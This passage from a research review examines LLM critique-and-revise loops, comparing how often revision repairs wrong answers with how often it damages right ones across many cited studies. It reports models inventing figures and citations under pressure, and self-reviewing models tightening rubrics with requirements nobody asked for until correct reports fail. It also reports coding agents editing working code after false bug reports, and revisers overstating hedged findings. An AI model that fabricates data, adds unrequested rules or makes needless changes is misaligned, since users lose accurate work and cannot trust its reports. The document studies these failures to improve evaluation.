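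The separate tests show the base-rate effect. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Claude's initial accuracy was 32.3%. Chain-of-Verification repaired 31.6% of the wrong answers and damaged 8.1% of the correct ones, which implies a gain of about 19 points. Both rates were better on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents, at 52.1% repair and 6.7% damage. But Claude started at 88.3% there, so the implied gain was only 0.2 points. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, so the exact values are uncertain.

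A much larger study followed in September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared first and revised answers from 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The table gives rates for six of them, with the break-even point calculated from the two rates:

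| Model and test | First accuracy | r | d | Change in points | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
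| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 | 91% |

The two Llama models had the same repair rate, but the smaller one was more than three times as likely to damage a right answer. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points while the larger model's fell, because most of the smaller model's first answers were wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had similar repair and damage rates on both of its tests, but its accuracy rose on the test where it started low and fell slightly on the one where it started high. Its maths result should be treated with some caution because about half of its first attempts reached the limit on reasoning length before they finished.

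Llama-3.1-8B had the best gain in the table but also did the most damage, repairing 381 answers and spoiling 44 of the 230 it had got right. Anyone who saw only the rise in accuracy would not know about the 44. In a report, the repaired and damaged figures have different uses, so correcting two numbers in an appendix does not make up for spoiling the revenue figure in the summary, particularly if someone had already checked it. Zhang suggests giving damage more weight than repair where it does more harm, though the experiments weight them equally.

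Zhang also tested a gate, a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to revise it. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. But with Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while accuracy with the gate stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on fresh examples.

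Repair and damage rates depend on the procedure as well as the model. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ and found that all of them reduced average accuracy, and that stronger encouragement to switch answers added more damage than repair. In code, Reitich found that showing the reviser another model's work raised the damage rate for working programs from 7.8% to 28.0%.

### Whether newer models overturn the 2023 finding

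Newer models have produced clear gains, but mostly on tasks where the answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues, in June 2026, found that self-correction improved accuracy on every benchmark when they pooled their five models. They reported repairs and damage as shares of all questions. Dividing by the share that was wrong or right at first gives the two rates:

| Model and test | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | r | d |
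|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reasoning (open answers) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reasoning (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

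The logic puzzles ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula. Finding one is hard, but a model can check a proposed answer by substituting the values. On these puzzles, none of the five models turned more than about 6% of its right answers into wrong ones. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points overall while losing more than three-quarters of the answers it had got right.

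Tao and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion a month later. On multiple-choice maths, revision raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for extended reasoning, from 94.8% to 95.3%, while the other four main models stayed level or fell slightly. Revision made all five models less accurate at inferring a film's rating from the text of a review, whereas human annotators improved on both tasks. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed broadly the same pattern. The prompt probably explains part of the loss, since it asked the model to agree or disagree with an earlier answer. A neutral prompt reduced the loss on the ratings but did not remove it.

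Tao and colleagues argue that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the answer without outside information. The logic puzzle results suggest this is too strong as a practical rule. A puzzle's formula contains everything needed to check an answer, and on a second pass the model can use information it had but didn't use on the first. A film review gives the model no comparable way to check its rating.

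The broad finding from 2023, that accuracy falls when models review their own reasoning, no longer holds. But models still damage right answers when they have no good way to tell which ones are wrong, which was Huang and colleagues' explanation for the finding. Reasoning models often have little left to gain from review because they already check much of their work before they answer. CorrectBench found only marginal improvements for them.

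These experiments don't include the strongest current models, which are newer. Stav and colleagues also compared revised answers with a single first attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the critique. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote over nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on school maths, while a debate among copies of the model using the same number of responses scored 83.0%.

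### From answers to figures in a report

The update formula applies to figures in a report as well as to answers, if someone can classify each figure as right or wrong. The base-rate effect will often be stronger for figures, because a draft written from a table may have few errors. If one figure in 40 is wrong, the repair rate must be 39 times the damage rate for revision to break even. A reviser with a repair rate of 35%, like that of the two Llama models, could damage no more than 0.9% of the right figures without lowering accuracy.

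The measured rates are unlikely to carry over to report revision. In question answering, damage usually means that the model reconsiders a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. A model revising a report may round a figure, give it the wrong unit or attach it to the wrong year while shortening a sentence, without reconsidering whether the figure is correct. Damage could be rarer than in these tests because copying a number is easier than solving a problem again, but an instruction to cut text can also lead the model to alter figures for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

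If the critic has the source table, checking a revenue figure is closer to checking a logic puzzle than to judging a film review. Without the table, repair rates from multiple-choice tests overstate how often a model would correct the figure, because a guess can succeed on those tests. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their maths answers were wrong, GPT-4o repaired 33.4% of its wrong answers, almost exactly the 33.3% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options. A wrong revenue figure has no short list of alternatives, so a guess would almost never repair it.

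In a report, unlike in question answering, a reviser can also delete or add figures. Deleting a correct figure that the report required is damage. Deleting a wrong one removes a false statement but leaves a gap, so it should not count as a repair. The formula excludes added figures because they were not in the draft. An experimenter has to count them separately, or a reviser that invents numbers could have a damage rate of zero.

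## False alarms and missed errors in critics

The repair rate and the damage rate describe a whole round of revision, so they combine the critic's mistakes with the reviser's. Developers who want to improve a loop need to measure the critic separately. A critic that flags correct figures needs a different fix from one that misses wrong ones.

### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe a critic's accuracy:

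- Precision = real faults reported ÷ all faults reported
- Recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults in the draft

False alarms lower a critic's precision, and missed errors lower its recall. Neither measure means much alone, because a critic can get perfect recall by flagging every figure, or perfect precision by making only one complaint, if that complaint is correct.

Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong. The critic flags 40 of the wrong figures and 38 of the 950 right ones. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, and its precision is 40/78, or 51%. The effect on the reports depends on what the reviser does next. The table assumes that the reviser corrects every wrong figure it acts on and spoils every right figure it acts on.

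| What the reviser does | Wrong figures repaired | Right figures damaged | Right figures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every complaint | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Acts on every complaint | 40 | 38 | 952 |
| Dismisses 30 of the 38 false alarms | 40 | 8 | 982 |

Precision also depends on the quality of the draft. This critic flags 4% of correct figures. If 400 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, it would report 320 real faults and 24 false ones, for a precision of 93%. A test on drafts full of planted errors will therefore make a critic look more precise than it would be on good drafts. The share of correct figures that it flags transfers better from one set of drafts to another.

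A reviser can also damage a figure that nobody complained about, as in the revenue example, where the critic objected only to the style. Let f be the share of right figures that the critic flags, a the probability that the reviser spoils a figure after a false alarm, and c the probability that it spoils a right figure without one. The damage rate is then

d = fa + (1 − f)c

Even a critic with no false alarms leaves d equal to c. If accidental repairs are rare, the repair rate is roughly recall multiplied by the share of reported faults that the reviser fixes.

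### Repeated bug-fixing without tests

The most detailed evidence on false alarms comes from software. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had models repeatedly search the same program for bugs. They chose 20 programming-contest problems at random and 40 C++ submissions for each, some correct and some not. A typical program was about 40 lines long. In each round, the model received the current version but no record of earlier changes, no test results and no problem statement. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test within the time limit.

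They tried two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two ways of editing. With block edits, the model named the single most important bug and supplied a replacement for the faulty passage, or reported that there was no bug. With whole-file edits, it wrote out the entire corrected program. These are the repair rates (r) and damage rates (d) per round at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness:

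| Starting programs and edits | Gemini r | Gemini d | Qwen r | Qwen d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, block edits | 0.062 | 0.293 | 0.041 | 0.424 |
| Correct, whole-file edits | 0.040 | 0.165 | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| Incorrect, block edits | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.004 | 0.440 |
| Incorrect, whole-file edits | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

When Qwen made block edits to programs that started out correct, its damage rate of 0.424 was about ten times its repair rate of 0.041. Because the programs started out correct, the repair rate measures how often Qwen fixed damage it had done itself. If both rates stayed constant, about 9% of the programs would work in the long run.

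The repair rate exceeded the damage rate in only one of the 16 combinations of model, starting point, edit style and temperature. In that combination, Gemini made whole-file edits to incorrect programs at temperature 0, with a repair rate of 0.101 (standard error 0.007) and a damage rate of 0.073 (standard error 0.015). Chance could explain a gap of that size.

Many runs never settled. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a formula for the length of a piece of text, although it concluded in its explanation that the "+ 1" belonged there. In the next round it put the "+ 1" back, while criticising the version that contained it. At temperature 0 the same input should always produce the same output, so a model that returns to an earlier version will repeat the sequence forever. Some of these cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one, so the result depended on when the loop stopped.

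Block edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting a whole file can keep its logic consistent, while one that changes a single passage may have to compensate elsewhere in the next round. This complicates the common advice to make small edits. Small edits protect the surrounding text, but if the critic must find one new fault per round, it has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

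The researchers also looked inside Qwen for what makes it edit. They recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on programs it confidently classed as buggy and on those it confidently classed as bug-free. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, which gave them a direction along which to push the activations. Pushing towards "bug-free" stopped all editing, so every correct program survived and no incorrect one was repaired. Pushing towards "buggy" produced slightly more rounds of editing, but the model began to quote code that was not in the file, and its edits failed.

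In a toy example, Qwen reported a fault in a correct program that prints "Hello, World!" when pushed strongly towards "buggy". When pushed strongly towards "bug-free", it approved a program that prints "Hello, Word!", though it had corrected this typo without any push. The direction appears to control how readily the model reports a bug, so moving along it trades false alarms for missed errors.

These rates should not be applied to critiques of numerical reports. Both models are small and much less capable than current ones. One wrong character can make a program fail every test, whereas each figure in a report can be right or wrong independently. The models also had no problem statement, so they had to guess what each program was for. A critic that sees a report without its source data is in a similar position, and the study is best read as evidence about critique loops of that kind.

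### Acting on a false alarm

Larger models also make unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the correct fixes, and then gave each report to a coding agent. Each report was now a false alarm, so the agent should have left the code alone. Five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, edited the working code in 35% to 65% of cases. These percentages measure how often a reviser acts on a baseless complaint, not how often its edits break the program.

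Instructions made a large difference. For two of the models, the researchers added an instruction to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or make no change. They also tested 150 tasks in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, so that the code still needed work:

| Model and instruction | Left fixed code alone (correct) | Left faulty code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
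| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reproduce, then fix or abstain | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reproduce, then fix or abstain | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent left faulty code unchanged at least as often as fixed code. The new instruction made both models edit less often, but it did not help them identify which programs needed editing. The faulty patches may have been unusually hard to detect. The tasks were also difficult, since the two models solved only about a quarter of them from the original code.

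Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help unless the prompt also presented doing nothing as acceptable. Without that option, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 65% and GPT-5.4 mini fell to 47.5%. More reasoning made little difference. Telling a reviser to keep a figure unless the table contradicts it will probably reduce pointless changes, but anyone who does this should also measure how many real errors survive because of it.

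False alarms occur even when the model can read the exact value at issue. *What to Format and How* (Rao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 formatting tasks in Word documents, such as setting font sizes and margins. In the paper's system, a model finally compares the new settings with the instruction and tries again if it judges that they don't match. The researchers tested four models with and without this mechanism. On tasks where only the model's own judgement had triggered a correction, the mechanism changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.7 percentage points. On tasks where only a failed command had triggered a retry, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 6.1 points.

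Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to models finding violations in correctly formatted text and then "correcting" them. They do not report how often this happened, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The result is still relevant to figures, because a revenue of $46.2 million, like a margin of 2.5 cm, either matches the required value or does not.

A direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback appeared in August 2026. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares Self-Refine, in which the model's own critique guides the revision, with Self-Debug, in which the model also sees what happened when the program ran. Seven models each took three Python benchmarks, which makes 21 combinations, and both methods revised the same first drafts:

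| Method | Combinations improved | Unchanged | Made worse | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely broke programs that were already correct, while Self-Refine often introduced more errors than it fixed. This is probably because a successful run gives the model no failure to fix, whereas asking for criticism encourages it to find fault whether or not the program is correct. Execution results helped only when the model used them to produce a working fix, so even with good feedback, the model still had to be competent at revision.

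*Toward Epistemic Stability* requires the critic to name exactly three flaws, even if the draft has fewer. If a draft contains only one real fault, the critic's precision can be no higher than one in three. An LLM judge preferred the revised version in all 10 trials of this method, but the same model wrote, criticised, revised and judged the text, and every trial used the same prompt. The researchers did not count false alarms, and they warn that the model may have named three matters of style instead of three real errors. Complaints about style can still lead to data errors if the reviser rewrites a sentence that contains a figure.

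### A critic without the source data

A critic that cannot see the source data can test only whether a figure is plausible and whether it agrees with the rest of the text. Suppose the writer misreads the 2025 revenue as $42.6 million, calculates growth from that number, and writes, "Revenue rose 1.9% to $42.6 million in 2025." The growth rate is ordinary and consistent with the stated revenue, so the critic has no reason to object.

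The critic would have a better chance of catching an error if the draft gave inconsistent figures, for example 2024 revenue of $41.8 million, growth of 10.5% and 2025 revenue of $42.6 million. It could tell that one of the three must be wrong, but not which one. A reviser told to resolve the contradiction might change the correct growth rate to match the incorrect revenue, which would make the sentence consistent but leave it with two errors instead of one.

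A critic that judges figures by plausibility can also raise false alarms. If revenue really had tripled after an acquisition, a critic without the table might well question the number. Unusual figures are often the most important in a report, so this kind of critic tends to question correct figures that readers particularly need.

Access to the source does not guarantee that the critic will use it fully. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three Claude models received a complete inventory of a simulated cloud system and a report on its security weaknesses. Some of the reports left out a serious weakness. When asked for an overall verdict, Sonnet 5.5 passed all of these incomplete reports, Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% and Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%. A checklist of six specific questions, written by hand for each system, caught every flaw.

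The request for an overall verdict did not include an instruction to check for omissions. A critic can spot a wrong figure by examining the report, but to notice a missing one it has to start from the source and look for what the report left out. Instructions to check only whether a draft's statements are true will do little for completeness.

### Misread tables

A critic with the table can misread it, and if it makes the same mistake as the writer, it will approve the error. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make data referencing errors, which are citing a value that does not match the table or leaving out values that the task requires. In one example, a model reported an entry from the organisations column as the name of an award. In another, it listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October.

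The researchers tested mostly small open models. The table gives the share of responses with at least one such error:

| Model and task | Responses with an error |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, general table questions | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, general table questions | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, same questions, with a warning not to miscite or omit | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial questions | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, writing a description from a table | 18.5% |
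| Llama 4 Scout, general table questions | 46.5% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the rate on general questions fell from 35.5% for the smallest model to 14.0% for the largest tested. Stronger models would probably do better. An explicit warning to match the table exactly removed only about a tenth of the errors.

Scoring only the final answer would have hidden many of these mistakes. Among Qwen3-8B's responses to general questions, 46.9% of those containing an error still reached the right answer. A model can misread a score and still correctly answer a question such as "which team won more games?", but in a report the misread score might appear in the text.

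Several of the models made these errors even though they reconsider their work as they reason, a form of self-critique within a single response. Yang and colleagues found that a model often repeated its first misreading, relying more on what it had already written than on the table. A critic that reads the draft before the table may have the same problem, even when it has the correct data.

The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to detect errors. Although the judge had the table, it sometimes accepted a misreading because of the response it was reviewing. The researchers therefore gave it the correct answer to each question, and a manual check then found it 92.67% accurate. A critic of a new report has no answer key, so it is likely to catch a smaller share of the errors.

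The researchers also trained a small critic, with 4 billion parameters, that is given the table and the question but not the correct answer. Whenever the critic flagged a passage, the original model discarded it and wrote a new one. The share of responses with errors fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 14.0% to 10.1% on general questions and from 33.6% to 31.2% on financial ones.

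This critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.2% on a test in which half the passages contained errors. If its precision and recall were both 78%, it would have flagged about 22% of the correct passages. In a set where one passage in 20 contained an error, only about 16% of the passages it flagged would then contain one. These false alarms do fairly little harm in this method, because each one leads to a fresh reading of the table instead of an instruction to change a particular figure.

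### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Models are better at correcting a mistake in someone else's words than the same mistake in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, demonstrated this by planting identical errors in two places. In one version the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, appeared in the user's message. In the other it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as

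1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but did not use it.

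Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Tsui attributes the difference between ordinary chat models and reasoning models to their training data. The examples used to train chat models rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it, while those used for reasoning models contain many such corrections.

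A critique-and-revise loop usually avoids this form of the problem because it sends the finished draft to the critic as new input. In a second experiment, more relevant to such loops, Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum, since they count only errors that a model demonstrably could have caught. The model may have lacked the knowledge to catch the others. The gap between the two experiments is a reason for caution about tests that use planted errors, because a self-critic's recall can be far higher on planted errors than on the mistakes in its own drafts. The model made its own mistakes because they seemed right to it, while a planted error may be one that it would never make.

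Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in training. They trained a second version of their small critic on errors that a program had inserted by rule. This version improved on material close to its training data but got worse on financial tables and on responses from Llama 4 Scout, apparently because it had learned the quirks of the insertion rules. Planted errors remain useful for measuring a critic, but some of the test drafts should contain errors that the writer model made.

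### Checklists that a model revises

Developers often give a critic a rubric, a list of questions that a good draft must satisfy. A model can review the rubric as well as the draft, and Asgari and colleagues tested this with rubrics they wrote by hand for 12 simulated cloud systems. A report had to satisfy every question to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the rubrics over four rounds, with a general instruction to look for ambiguity and gaps.

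The rubrics passed 35 of 36 correct reports (97.2%) at the start, but only 2 of 36 (5.6%) after four rounds. A repeat run with the same model ended at 11.1%. Haiku 5.5 also finished at 5.6%, while Sonnet 5.5 finished at 63.9%. Many of the new questions were about whether the report recommended a remedy, which the task had never required. Used as a critic, the final rubric from the first run would have raised at least one false alarm about nearly every correct report.

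Because a report must satisfy every question, such drift can cause many correct reports to fail even when no single question looks unreasonable. If each of 10 questions wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the failures are independent, only 0.95¹⁰ of correct reports pass, or about 60%.

Self-review also led to missed errors. The researchers had separately improved a model-written rubric by showing Opus 36 reports with the correct verdicts, and the improved version included a question about whether the report covered every real weakness in the system. This version caught all 12 reports with unplanned omissions. Opus then reviewed the rubric without the verdicts and removed the coverage question from nearly every system's list, calling it vague. In two runs, the number caught fell to three and to one.

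Tests written by the model did not reveal that a rubric was too strict. The researchers tried them on a different rubric, written by Opus, that initially passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote sample reports with the verdicts it expected, a judge graded them, and the model revised the rubric wherever the judge's verdict differed from the expected one. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of 72 samples in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports at the end. The model had put its own unnecessary requirements into the samples that were supposed to pass. A single revision based on 36 reports with verified verdicts raised the pass rate above 80%.

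Whether a change in the rubric counts as drift depends on the standard. Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that human annotators had marked as faithful to their sources or not. The annotators had tolerated small errors, and the learned rubric initially allowed them too. Self-review removed this allowance on the grounds that misquoted numbers and dates are unfaithful even in minor details, and the share of answers marked faithful that passed fell from 71.4% to 46.4%. Someone checking a financial report might well prefer the stricter rule, so the developer has to choose the rule and then keep the loop from changing it.

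### Repeated critique and correlated errors

If one critique misses an error, it is tempting to run another. Suppose each critique finds 60% of the errors in a draft. If the misses are independent, three critiques together overlook 0.4³ of the errors, or 6.4%. But critiques by the same model may keep missing the same ones. Let h be the share of errors that the critic can never see, for example because it always misreads a certain column heading, and let q be the chance that one critique finds any other error. After k critiques, the share still missed is

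h + (1 − h)(1 − q)ᵏ

With h at 30% and q at six-sevenths, a single critique again finds 60% of the errors, but repeating it helps much less. The last column of the table shows how false alarms accumulate if each critique independently flags 4% of correct figures.

| Critiques | Errors missed, independent | Errors missed, h = 30% | Right figures flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% |
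| 2 | 16.0% | 31.4% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% | 11.5% |

In the correlated case, the third critique finds about 1% of the errors and flags nearly 4% more of the correct figures, so on a good draft it is likely to do more harm than good.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the critic misses certain errors in every round, it gets no new information between rounds, and its false alarms differ from one critique to the next. If the false alarms were as repetitive as the misses, extra critiques would not help, but they would do no harm.

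Two papers offer some support for the assumption about invisible errors. *Toward Epistemic Stability* describes very similar answers, generated separately from one prompt, that could share the same omission, so agreement between them did not prove they were complete. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovery from a failed first attempt depended overwhelmingly on the task. This would be expected if some errors were nearly always fixable and others hardly ever, but it does not distinguish failures to find a fault from failures to fix it.

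Table reading is a partial counterexample. Yang and colleagues found that a model could often avoid a data referencing error by answering again from scratch, which suggests that many misreadings are random slips. They drew eight answers to each question and looked at the questions where only some answers contained such an error. On general table questions, a majority vote without a critic raised accuracy from 64.6% to 70.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.0% to 64.1% for Llama 4 Scout.

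This result and the finding that models repeat a misreading once they have written it down suggest that the draft itself causes much of the correlation. A second reading of the table by a model that has not seen the draft should be more independent than a second critique of the draft. If the two readings give different revenue figures, a reviewer can check that entry in the table.

### A different model as critic

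A second model might miss different errors, which would lower h, but the available evidence is inconclusive. The small table-reading critic reduced errors in other models' responses, but its developers had trained it for that job, so the gain may not come from its being a different model. The critic was built on a Qwen model and trained on responses from Qwen3-8B, so if an unrelated critic had an advantage, it should have helped Llama 4 Scout more than Qwen3-8B. On general table questions, it removed 21% of Llama 4 Scout's faulty responses and 28% of Qwen3-8B's, and on the other two datasets the proportions were about equal.

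*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* examines smaller, cheaper models as critics within Self-Refine and reports that the method did not reliably improve the correctness of programs. This is discouraging for weak critics without test results, but leaves open whether an equally strong model from another developer would help.

Asgari and colleagues had Haiku, Sonnet and Opus apply the same rubrics to the same reports. Haiku and Opus each agreed with Sonnet on at least 97% of the individual questions. When revising the hand-written rubrics, all three models made them stricter. Another model from the same developer may therefore be a less independent check than it appears.

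A proper test would give two critics the same drafts, source table, instructions and amount of computation, and record which errors each one missed. If each critic misses 40% of the errors and the misses are independent, about 16% of the errors should be missed by both. If both miss the same 35%, most of their misses are shared. The test also needs a control in which one model criticises the draft twice, because in Kwon's code-review experiment a second pass helped about as much with or without an exchange between models.

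## Changed numbers and altered claims in revised prose

A reviser can keep every digit and still change what a text reports. It helps to count five changes separately. The table shows each one applied to the corrected revenue text: "Revenue rose 10.5% in 2025, to $46.2 million. Operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points, to 11.9%."

| Change | Possible revision | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| New unsupported number | "Revenue rose 10.5%, against 6% for the industry" | The source table has no industry figure |
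| Changed value or unit | "Operating margin fell 0.5%" | Percent in place of percentage points |
| Stronger claim | "Revenue growth accelerated to 10.5%" | The table has no earlier growth rate |
| Weaker claim | "Revenue appears to have risen by roughly 10.5%" | The table gives no reason for doubt |
| Supported claim withdrawn | "These figures do not establish that revenue grew" | They do, since 46.2 is more than 41.8 |

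The stronger and weaker versions both keep "10.5%", so a check that only matches numerals would pass both. A revision that withdraws a claim can also keep all the figures next to a sentence that denies what they show. Experimental evidence is much better on strengthened and weakened claims than on invented or altered figures.

### Polishing an approved paragraph

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested revision directly in *Paper Pilot*, a proposal for tying every claim in a scientific paper to evidence that a person has approved. They wrote three paragraphs based on made-up data. Each paragraph reported its figures correctly and qualified its conclusions. They then gave each paragraph and its data to two OpenAI models and asked them to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Each model worked under two prompts, an ordinary one and a protective one that restricted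 it to the approved evidence. Under each prompt, GPT-4o mini revised each paragraph 10 times and GPT-5.2 did so five times.

A program compared each revision with the original. It counted a revision as drifted if it added a number absent from the data, added superlatives or promotional comparisons, or removed hedges such as "may".

| Model and prompt | Superlatives added | Hedges removed | Revisions that drifted |
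|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 54 | 96 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini, protective | 0 | 29 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 2 | 55 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.2, protective | 0 | 11 | 9 of 15 |

All 45 revisions drifted under the ordinary prompt, compared with 28 of 45 (62%) under the protective one. The protective prompt eliminated added superlatives and reduced lost hedges from 151 to 40. GPT-5.2 added almost no superlatives even under the ordinary prompt, but it removed slightly more hedges per revision than GPT-4o mini (3.7 against 3.2). Checking only for promotional language would therefore make GPT-5.2's revisions seem much safer than they were.

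Jha and colleagues count added numbers as drift but give no separate total for them. The lost hedges could account for the whole 45 out of 45 result, so it is not a rate of invented figures. The researchers describe the drift that remained under the protective prompt as cautious phrases that became firmer without any new number or comparison.

The scoring would also miss two swapped figures, a deleted figure or an unnecessary new hedge, though it would usually count an altered value as a new number because that value would be missing from the data. It also doesn't distinguish lost hedges that mattered from harmless cuts, such as dropping one of the two hedges in "may possibly".

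Jha and colleagues call the test preliminary. The material was synthetic, and repeated revisions of the same three paragraphs provide much less information than 45 independent revisions would. There was no critic, and the word "compelling" could be read as a request to strengthen the text. Still, the test shows that a model given the correct data can overstate the findings when asked to improve the style.

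### Requests for a number that does not exist

Jha and colleagues got clearer evidence on invented numbers from a drafting test, in which the same two models wrote results sections from small synthetic datasets. Each request listed five findings to report, two of which needed a quantity that the data did not contain, such as a p-value or a processing time.

Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mini invented a number for all 60 of these impossible requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 22 of 30. Under the protective prompt, GPT-4o mini invented a number for 16 of 60, while GPT-5.2 invented none and left a marked placeholder each time.

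A critic can easily ask for results that the draft doesn't contain. *HLER* (2026) describes a system in which several model agents produce economics papers. The system's reviewer agent asked for additional robustness checks in 10 of 12 first drafts. This advice is useful if the reviser can run the analysis, but a reviser that can only edit the text has to decline or make up a result.

Jha and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to a critique of this kind, though it concerns citations. The models wrote a literature review under the protective prompt and left placeholders where the approved papers offered no support. In a second message, the researchers told them that the editor would not accept placeholders and demanded real citations. GPT-4o mini complied on 26 of 36 topics, usually by citing papers outside the approved set. GPT-5.2 complied on 2 of 24 and otherwise asked the user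 to supply suitable papers. The models had followed the protective rules in every case before the second message, so at least a weaker model can follow a rule while drafting and then break it at the first complaint.

### Revising for a reviewer

When the instruction is to satisfy a reviewer, the changes tend to go the other way. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed the 482 claims in them and then recorded what each revision did to every claim. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision stated that the original claim did not hold or had not been shown.

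In each of three rounds of their review-and-revise chains, a model read a paragraph as a peer reviewer, listed its main weaknesses, and revised it to address them. The model saw nothing else from the paper, so this was self-critique without the source data. In a control chain, the model only polished the paragraph. The table shows the percentage of the original claims affected. The last two columns add up the softened, retracted and dropped claims.

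| Model and procedure | Softened, round 1 | Retracted, round 1 | Dropped, round 1 | Total, round 1 | Total, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, review and revise | 32 | 10.8 | 7 | 50 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, review and revise | 32 | 18.3 | 9 | 59 | 73 |
| GPT-6-astra, review and revise | 27 | 25.3 | 8 | 60 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, review and revise | 20 | 1.2 | 9 | 30 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, polish only | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
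| GPT-6-astra, polish only | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, polish only | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

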